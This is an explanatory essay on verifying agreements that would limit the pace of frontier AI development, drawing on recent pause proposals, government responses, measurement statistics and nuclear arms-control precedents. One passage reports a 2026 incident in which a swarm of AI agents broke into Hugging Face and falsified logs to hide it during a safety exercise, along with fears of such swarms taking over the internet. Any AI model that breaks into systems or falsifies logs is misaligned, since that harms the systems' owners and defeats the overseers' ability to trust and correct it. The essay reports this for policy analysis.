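# Verifying agreements that limit the pace of AI development

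## What pacing AI development means and who has asked for it

Pacing AI development means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve while work on them continues. A rule that does this is called a pace limit, or speed limit. A halt, or pause, would stop capability from advancing for a time, and a ban would forbid an activity or product with no end date, though people who call for "pacing" do not all distinguish these terms in the same way. The systems at issue are frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Because these companies compete, as do the two governments, a pace limit based on trust alone would probably not last long. Much of the difficulty is in verification, which means one party checking that another is keeping to the limit.

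### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. Pretraining sets most of these values. Developers feed the network a huge body of text, code and images and have it predict each next fragment from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the values slightly to make the right fragment more likely. This takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but is not very good at following instructions or finishing long tasks.

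In post-training, developers show the model examples of good work and then have it practise. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a person, a program or another model grades the attempt. Training then adjusts the model to produce more work like the attempts that earned high grades. This practice can itself use a lot of computing, and it produced a good part of the recent gains in programming and mathematics.

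Researchers run many experiments around both stages. They try ideas on small models and use the few that work in the big run. Through these experiments, which are less visible to outsiders than the big run, researchers learn how to improve the next model.

AI progress depends on three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity used to train, run and experiment on models. Data includes text from the web and, increasingly, practice tasks with answers that a machine can check. Algorithms are the methods, and better ones give the same capability for less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company can do with its existing chips what would have taken twice as many before. Outsiders can observe compute far more easily than algorithms. A large data center shows up in satellite images and draws power that someone has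 to supply, while a better training method may be a few lines of code or something a researcher remembers when she changes jobs.

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then help even more in building the next ones. In its full form, no human takes part. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on 30 November 2026 that this has not happened yet. He thinks models could become capable of it "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The partial form is under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is far short of a runaway process, but it measures only one company at one moment, and the worry is about what happens as each faster-built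 model helps build the next.

Verification means the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. It relies on evidence that would look different if the other party were cheating. A promise isn't such evidence, because a party that plans to cheat will promise just as readily. Suppose two countries agree to cap the computing used for frontier research, and each declares its data centers. Inspectors can visit the declared sites and check what the chips are doing. Each country must also look for sites the other didn't declare, which is usually harder. The methods have to catch cheating early enough for the honest party to respond, without raising so many false alarms that the agreement collapses. Inspections may also expose secrets that the inspectors could steal.

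### The calls of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key players, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not act. They included Elon Musk and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No lab paused. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was because none of the labs could be confident that the others would follow.

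In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow down AI development. Lawfare quotes the company's conditions for a meaningful pause, under which several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These conditions are sensible, but they are demanding enough that a company can endorse them and continue at full speed for years while nobody meets them. Lawfare notes that even before the parties settle these questions, American antitrust law might prohibit competitors from agreeing to a pause. A limit on pace would face most of the same conditions, and the parties would also have to agree on how fast development may go.

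The following month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", they argued, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

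The signers asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. They named no maximum speed, no level of capability that would trigger a slowdown, no deadline and no penalty, and they committed their employers to nothing. This partly explains who was willing to sign, since someone who expects never to need a slowdown could do so in good conscience. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Even so, the people who lead an industry's research rarely ask a government for the means to restrain it.

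The personal comments under the statement vary. Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no single actor is willing to leave.

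### Amodei's three steps

In July, Amodei had asked for the option to slow down. On 12 September 2026, he argued for using it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly and that progress would still seem fast. He explicitly did not call for a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align their models (to make them reliably pursue what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

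Two things had changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, which he said had been drastically speeding up AI progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters count of nearly 700 agents, all built with OpenAI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, though this timeline is not a calculated forecast.

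He also explains why he favors in 2026 something he thought made little sense in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so even with more time, researchers could have learned little from them about how such behavior arises. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

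This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about other work. The signers of the 2023 letter also wanted time to build shared safety protocols and government oversight, and that work could be done without dangerous models to study. Three years later, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for someone to begin building the tools. The case for slowing now also depends on researchers being able to use a year or two to make models better aligned. Amodei may well be right that they can, but he is judging research that nobody has done yet.

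His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access close to that of an employee, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for the others.
- Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, he concedes, which is the antitrust problem again.
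- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), though endorsing a plan is much easier for a company than slowing down.

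### How governments answered

President Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

The Trump administration instead offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, notes that the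 accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves room for later legislation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. The outside auditors partly resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, but they check whether a company's safeguards work, and a company could pass every audit while improving its models as fast as it liked.

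On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would make the report due in early February 2027. Some members of Congress want much more than a pace limit. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

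The Chinese reaction was hostile to Amodei's essay but friendlier to cooperation in general. Amodei had written that pacing would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Editors at the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, described the plan as a move to blunt China's advance and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

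That last charge is unfair as it stands, since Amodei does want an agreement with China. But he also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing the American lead, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to distrust a limit that keeps it there. Amodei wants both the slowdown and the lead because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Beijing is very unlikely to accept that premise, so any agreement would have to rest on some other shared interest. There may be one, since China Daily's writers also argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

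After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. He said that before the channel could work, each government would need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship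 would allow.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington go further by using the dialogue to work with Beijing on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability, and that it prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting, summarised in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China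 leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held the separate November round that both governments had promised.

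As of 4 December 2026, no agreement between governments or companies that limits the pace of AI development appears to be in force. The accord covers safeguards, the incident channel covers warnings after something has gone wrong, and the Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) only outlines the legislation he would like to see. The closest existing measure is the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced with that essay, which binds only Anthropic.

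## How a speed limit differs from a ban or a halt

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period restricts dates but doesn't limit how much better each new model may be, so a company could follow it exactly and still improve its models faster every year. Several other proposals described as pacing also lack such a limit, which is easier to see when the rules are written in symbols.

Let F(t) be the capability of the best model a party has at time t, whether or not it has released it. There is no agreed scale for F, but suppose for now that inspectors have one. Suppose also that the scale is logarithmic, so each doubling of capability adds the same amount to F.

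| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ban on a level | F(t) never passes a fixed level L |
| Ban on an activity | Nobody does the activity; F itself is free |
| Halt | F(t) stays at or below its starting value until the halt ends |
| Pace limit | F rises by at most v in any month |
| Rising ceiling | F(t) stays at or below C + v × (months since the start) |
| Minimum delay | At least d days pass between one step up in F and the next |
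| Gate | F(t) stays below G until evaluators accept proof that passing G is safe |

The pace limit and the rising ceiling use the same v but treat a party that is behind differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries accept the same pace limit and the United States uses its full allowance, that gap never closes. Under a ceiling that starts at the American level, Chinese companies could catch up as fast as they are able. Amodei wants to keep the American lead and Beijing does not, so choosing between the formulas would probably be one of the harder points in a negotiation.

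A minimum delay limits how many steps a company can take in a given period, but not how large they are. With a 90-day delay, a company could take about four steps a year, and each could be enormous. A gate sets no pace, because a company with good evidence could pass as soon as it reached the gate, while one without such evidence might wait forever.

Amodei's legislative outline of November consists mostly of rules like these. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, which is a minimum delay. He also wants regulators to be able to block a model that falls short of the safety standard for its level of capability, which is a gate. The other three principles cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. None of the five sets a maximum rate. Andrew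 Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI complained that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating" (Common Dreams, 2026). This slightly overstates the problem, since a regulator could stop a company outright by blocking its model.

### Rules that are hard to classify

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay resembles a short halt, although the company's smaller-scale research continued and no other company had to wait. If the delay changes nothing else, Anthropic will reach each level of capability six weeks later but progress at the same rate. If a company's models became twice as capable each year (an invented figure), such a delay would make them about 8% less capable than they would otherwise have been, and that percentage would stay the same over time. Anthropic also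 says it will wait longer if its safeguards are still not good enough in January, which it will judge for itself.

A halt with a fixed restart date and no rule after it may protect less against a sudden leap in capability than a pace limit would. Suppose every company stops training for six months but keeps collecting research ideas and adding data centers. When the halt ends, F may jump to nearly where it would have been anyway. A pace limit would forbid that jump. Finke raises a similar worry about any agreement with an expiry date, since developers who expect no renewal can use the final period to prepare a bigger push.

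Some bans cover one route to better models and leave the others open. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Existing data centers would keep running, and developers would get more out of them with better algorithms. A cap on the compute used to train a model has the same gap. Finke points out that such a cap would not pause AI progress even if it were lower than what companies commonly use now, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

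*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued under a fixed cap, after five years the largest lawful training run could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. The cap would ban large training runs, but it would only limit the pace of F, and at a rate that nobody had chosen.

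### What an inspector has to prove

If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, inspectors can prove a breach by finding one such run. They don't need to know how many other runs there were or how good the resulting model is, and a log file or a reliable witness may be enough evidence.

Under a pace limit the same run is lawful. Inspectors have to estimate how much F rose over some period and compare that with the allowance, and every estimate has some error. In an example with invented numbers, the agreement lets capability grow 2.0x a year, and one party's capability is growing 2.3x. Inspectors can measure growth since the start with a standard error of 15%, so their figure is within 15% of the truth about two times in three.

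After one year the party is at 2.3, which is 15% over the limit of 2.0. That is about one standard error, and an honest party growing exactly 2.0x a year would get a reading that high by chance about one time in six. After two years the party is at 5.29, which is 32% over the limit of 4.0. That is about two standard errors, and an honest party would get a reading that high only about one time in forty.

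The inspectors also need to decide how high a reading must be before they accuse anyone. If they act on small excesses they will accuse honest parties, and if they wait for large ones they will miss real breaches. With errors that follow the usual bell curve, the choice looks like this:

| | Accuse at one standard error over the limit | Accuse at two |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm at one check, honest party at 2.0x | 16% | 2% |
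| Chance of catching the 2.3x party after one year | 50% | 16% |
| Chance of catching it after two years | 84% | 50% |

Over ten yearly checks with independent errors, an honest party growing at the limit would have an 82% chance of facing at least one false accusation under the strict rule and a 21% chance under the lenient one. If the governments already distrust each other, one false accusation might end the agreement. An honest party could protect itself by growing more slowly than the limit allows, but it would give up progress it was entitled to and would have to trust its rival to hold back too.

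Averaging four tests with independent errors would halve the standard error, so the 2.3x party would reach about two standard errors over the limit after one year instead of two years. But tests that similar people build from similar tasks tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error. The example also assumes that everyone agrees on where the party started. If the starting measurement had its own, independent 15% error, the excess after two years would shrink from about two standard errors to about 1.4.

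Measurement error mostly hides slow cheating, which produces only a small lead. After two years of growing 2.3x a year, a party would be ahead by about five months of permitted growth. A party that grew 4x a year would be more than two standard errors over the limit within six months. Whether a five-month lead is dangerous depends on how quickly the other side could respond.

All of this assumes that the party lets inspectors test its best model. If it hides a stronger one, the inspectors have to find it, as they would under a ban. The search is harder under a pace limit because a country may lawfully have plenty of the researchers, chips and electricity that a hidden project needs.

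### The case for stopping

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version of the case for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a likely cause of human extinction. Their agreement would start with the United States and China and aim for worldwide membership. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

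People could keep using existing models, but governments would limit training runs and prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. These restrictions might last for decades. The research ban makes the proposal a halt. Without it, the limit on training runs would have the same gap as every other compute cap.

A ban or halt is arguably easier to verify than a speed limit because evidence of a breach is easier to interpret. A warehouse with 50 unregistered H100s is a breach, whatever the owner was doing with them. If inspectors find an unfamiliar training method in an approved run, someone has probably done forbidden research. This argument is convincing for large projects but much less so for small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, around half of which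 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that much unmonitored, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find clusters so small. However, researchers need bigger experiments to learn which ideas still work at full scale, and those would be easier to notice.

Another premise is that a criminal ban would leave much less prohibited research to detect. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level, as companies obey the law, investors leave and the work becomes stigmatized. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the yearly improvement would fall from threefold to between 1% and 12%, and the limits on training runs would remain effective for decades. Progress would probably slow less than that, because research tends to have diminishing returns and the people who continued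 might be unusually good researchers.

Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says that it depends on credible enforcement. It is not based on data or a model. Its direction is surely right for companies and university researchers, most of whom want to avoid prison. But a government that runs a secret project will not prosecute its own scientists, and mistrust between governments is the main reason the agreement needs verification. The threat of prison also does not deter AI systems, which Scher expects to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement is in force. They are easy to copy and harder to detect than people. I would use the 1–10% figure only as a reasonable guess about law-abiding humans.

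Scher and colleagues also argue that verification becomes less effective wherever research continues. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors must track clusters a third as large each year, until even ordinary consumer computers matter. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. This is a serious problem for any pace limit based on compute. A limit on capability would be less affected, but it would need an agreed scale for F, which nobody has.

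Nobody can predict at what value of F a model becomes catastrophically dangerous, so a party that raises F slowly may still raise it too far. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 is not enough, and that Amodei's offer is more like 85. The comparison is fair about the uncertainty, but fog lifts if the driver waits. Researchers have to work out how to make AI safe, and they disagree about whether they can do that without developing it further.

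### The replies

One objection to a long halt is that it would give up too many benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and on that view a very large number of people would die because of decades of delay. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models and narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so the loss would be the additional benefits of better models. They think even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs that loss. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that careful development can reduce it, will reasonably disagree.

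Another reply is that governments will never agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a much milder limit, under which each company would add two weeks to the gap between its frontier releases, then lengthen the gap by two weeks after each release until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The post argues that rivals accept gradual, reciprocal limits more readily than a sudden stop, as they did in nuclear arms control. Release dates are public, so anyone could check compliance, but the dates reveal little about F, since a company could keep training stronger models and use them internally. A pace limit would require less of governments than a halt, but no government has accepted one either.

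Amodei's point that current models are worth studying doesn't by itself favor a pace limit over a halt, because researchers could study the same models during a halt. He also needs to show that researchers will learn things from the next, somewhat stronger models that they could not learn from current ones, or that those stronger models will do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues grant that a very cautious developer might succeed by having models do the research. They call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given it. They add that methods that work on models too weak to take over must eventually work on models that could, and that there will be only one chance to find out whether they do. This seems to be the main disagreement between supporters of a pace limit and supporters of a halt,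 and better inspection would not settle it.

### A targeted limit and a permanent ban

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress (IFP), propose a version of pacing that is neither clearly a speed limit nor clearly a ban or halt. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. It would also encourage companies to move talent and compute away from that research. Some of these resources would go to spreading useful AI through the economy, and some to making further automation safer by improving control of models or strengthening society's defenses.

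Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare now to restrict certain AI activities above a threshold, and to impose the restrictions only if the risks prove serious. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall, and they contrast it with "draconian" measures such as a ban on AI data centers. Their proposal sets no speed limit (v) for capability as a whole, so it would hold back less development than a general slowdown. But they leave open which activities to restrict, and an inspector would have to tell risky research from safety research when the same people may be doing both on the same chips.

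Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that combines a ban, a halt and an approval requirement, rather than a targeted limit. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also immediately halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill was unlikely to pass when the sponsors unveiled it in September.

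The bill also shows that a ban on a level of capability can have the same verification problems as a pace limit. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release uses a narrower definition, under which the system must exceed human performance across most domains. Some existing models arguably meet the broader definition. A regulator enforcing that definition would need to measure capability and draw a line, and would face the same false alarms and missed breaches as under a pace limit. A single sighting proves a breach only if the ban covers something an inspector can recognize on sight.

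### Ending or changing the rule

A halt needs a test for starting again, and a pace limit needs a rule for changing the speed. Finke calls any condition for loosening a limit a relaxation condition, and proposes four criteria for judging one. Accuracy means that the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability means that all parties can tell when someone has met it. A condition preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options:

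| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One joint project for building frontier AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
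| Better safety research and stronger defenses in society | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

The grades are one person's judgments, and the "medium" for accuracy given to incidents looks too high, because Finke concedes that a quiet period under restrictions is poor evidence that unrestricted development would be safe. Finke also concedes that someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose. The general pattern is still believable. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is the right thing to ask about, although experts may not agree on how much has been made.

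Scher and colleagues would lift their halt only after conditions such as years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would be much easier to end, since a regulator could be operating long before anyone knew how to make advanced AI safe. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to Amodei's gates, arguing that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, whoever had to decide when to end a halt would face the same problem.

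Finke recommends a five-year term for a compute cap, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. The notice is meant to let members stay ahead of an outside country that starts building.

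The effect of a deadlock matters as much as the test itself. A government that wants to race can end a fixed-term agreement by refusing to renew it, and one that wants no more AI progress can prolong an open-ended halt by refusing to accept that the test has been met. Deadlock has a milder effect under a pace limit because the speed stays where it was. That speed may no longer be safe if models have come closer to a dangerous level, so the agreement should say who can lower v quickly and on what evidence. It may also need a longer notice period for withdrawal than Finke's four months, because a country under a pace limit keeps its research teams and data centers at work and can speed up on the day it leaves.

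## Treaties that limited weapons without banning them

The closest precedents for a pace limit come from nuclear arms control, where governments several times limited a weapon while letting each other keep it. In each case they chose to limit something that inspectors or instruments could check, and the weapons usually kept improving in ways the agreement didn't cover.

### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

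In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One limited missile defenses. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze each country's long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). An official Pentagon history by the OSD Historical Office puts the limits for land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

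The two governments counted launchers because they could observe them by satellite. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* says negotiators therefore looked for limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. Missile silos suited this kind of limit because they are large, fixed and slow to build. But satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, and the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads.

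At the time, the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that can each hit a different target. By the mid-1970s it had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles. Its 1,054 land-based missiles then carried 2,154 warheads, about twice as many as with one each. Washington could accept a smaller number of launchers because it led in this technology. But the Soviet Union soon ended that lead by deploying its own MIRVs on bigger missiles. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the episode "the MIRV mistake". An American government that kept its strongest AI methods outside an agreement with China would be taking a similar risk.

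The framework that followed partly fixed this problem with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule relied on flight tests, which the other side could watch. Many people thought a complete ban on MIRVs had become impossible to verify once the tests were over, although Potter (1977) called this one of the more persistent myths about SALT. AI inspectors could use a similar rule and count each chip at its maximum performance, whatever its owner says it is doing. The rule would still not account for better algorithms, much as the limit on launchers did not account for MIRVs.

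### The proposal for six missile tests a year

In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter tried to limit improvement more directly. He told reporters that his proposal would cut the number of missiles, stop new weapons systems, and allow only six test firings of intercontinental missiles a year, with a limit for medium-range missiles too (Carter 1977, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*). Engineers use test flights to find faults and measure accuracy. The quota would have rationed those tests, so it was probably the closest Cold War equivalent to a limit on the pace of research.

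Moscow rejected the package. Soviet leaders thought it went against what they had agreed with President Gerald Ford at Vladivostok in 1974, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). Carter said in *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders* (Carter and Vance, 1977) that Moscow rejected it because the cuts were too radical a change. Neither explanation concerns the test quota, so the rejection is poor evidence about whether Moscow would have accepted a quota alone.

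The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, restricted new types of missile but set no yearly limit on tests. Baker notes that START I, the arms reduction treaty of 1991, required each country to let the other read the data that its missiles transmitted in flight, except for 11 uses of encryption or similar concealment a year. This let each country learn more from the other's tests but did not reduce the number of tests.

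A quota on missile tests would have had gaps even if both sides had kept to it, because engineers could have put more instruments on each flight and done more of the work on the ground. An AI company limited to six large training runs a year would likewise do more with small models. The limit on training runs would also be much harder to check, because a long-range missile flies for thousands of kilometers in view of foreign radar, while a training run happens inside a building and may look from outside like any other heavy use of chips.

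### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibits underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The aim was to stop either side from testing very large weapons, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Both sides could still test as often as they liked below the threshold, and they continued to develop new types of warhead.

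To check the limit, each side had to measure the other's explosions from far away. An explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismologists convert the strength of those waves (the magnitude) into a yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large tests at the American site in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

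In the years after 1976 the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The formula turns that into roughly 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site transmits it strongly. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan, and analysts have to subtract a correction from the magnitude before they use the formula. The result depends heavily on how large that correction is:

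| Correction | Yield at a measured magnitude of 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, an estimate from the shape of the signal | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, the figure Evernden and Marsh prefer | 175 kilotons |

The Reagan administration reported to Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh blame this finding on the official correction, which they say the government set too low when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* makes the opposite complaint, that the Carter administration introduced a correction to avoid challenging Moscow. Evernden and Marsh had the better case. Their figure of 175 kilotons is still above the limit, but they attribute the excess to possible small errors in the correction or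 the formula, or to slight breaches.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to break the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be slightly too high.

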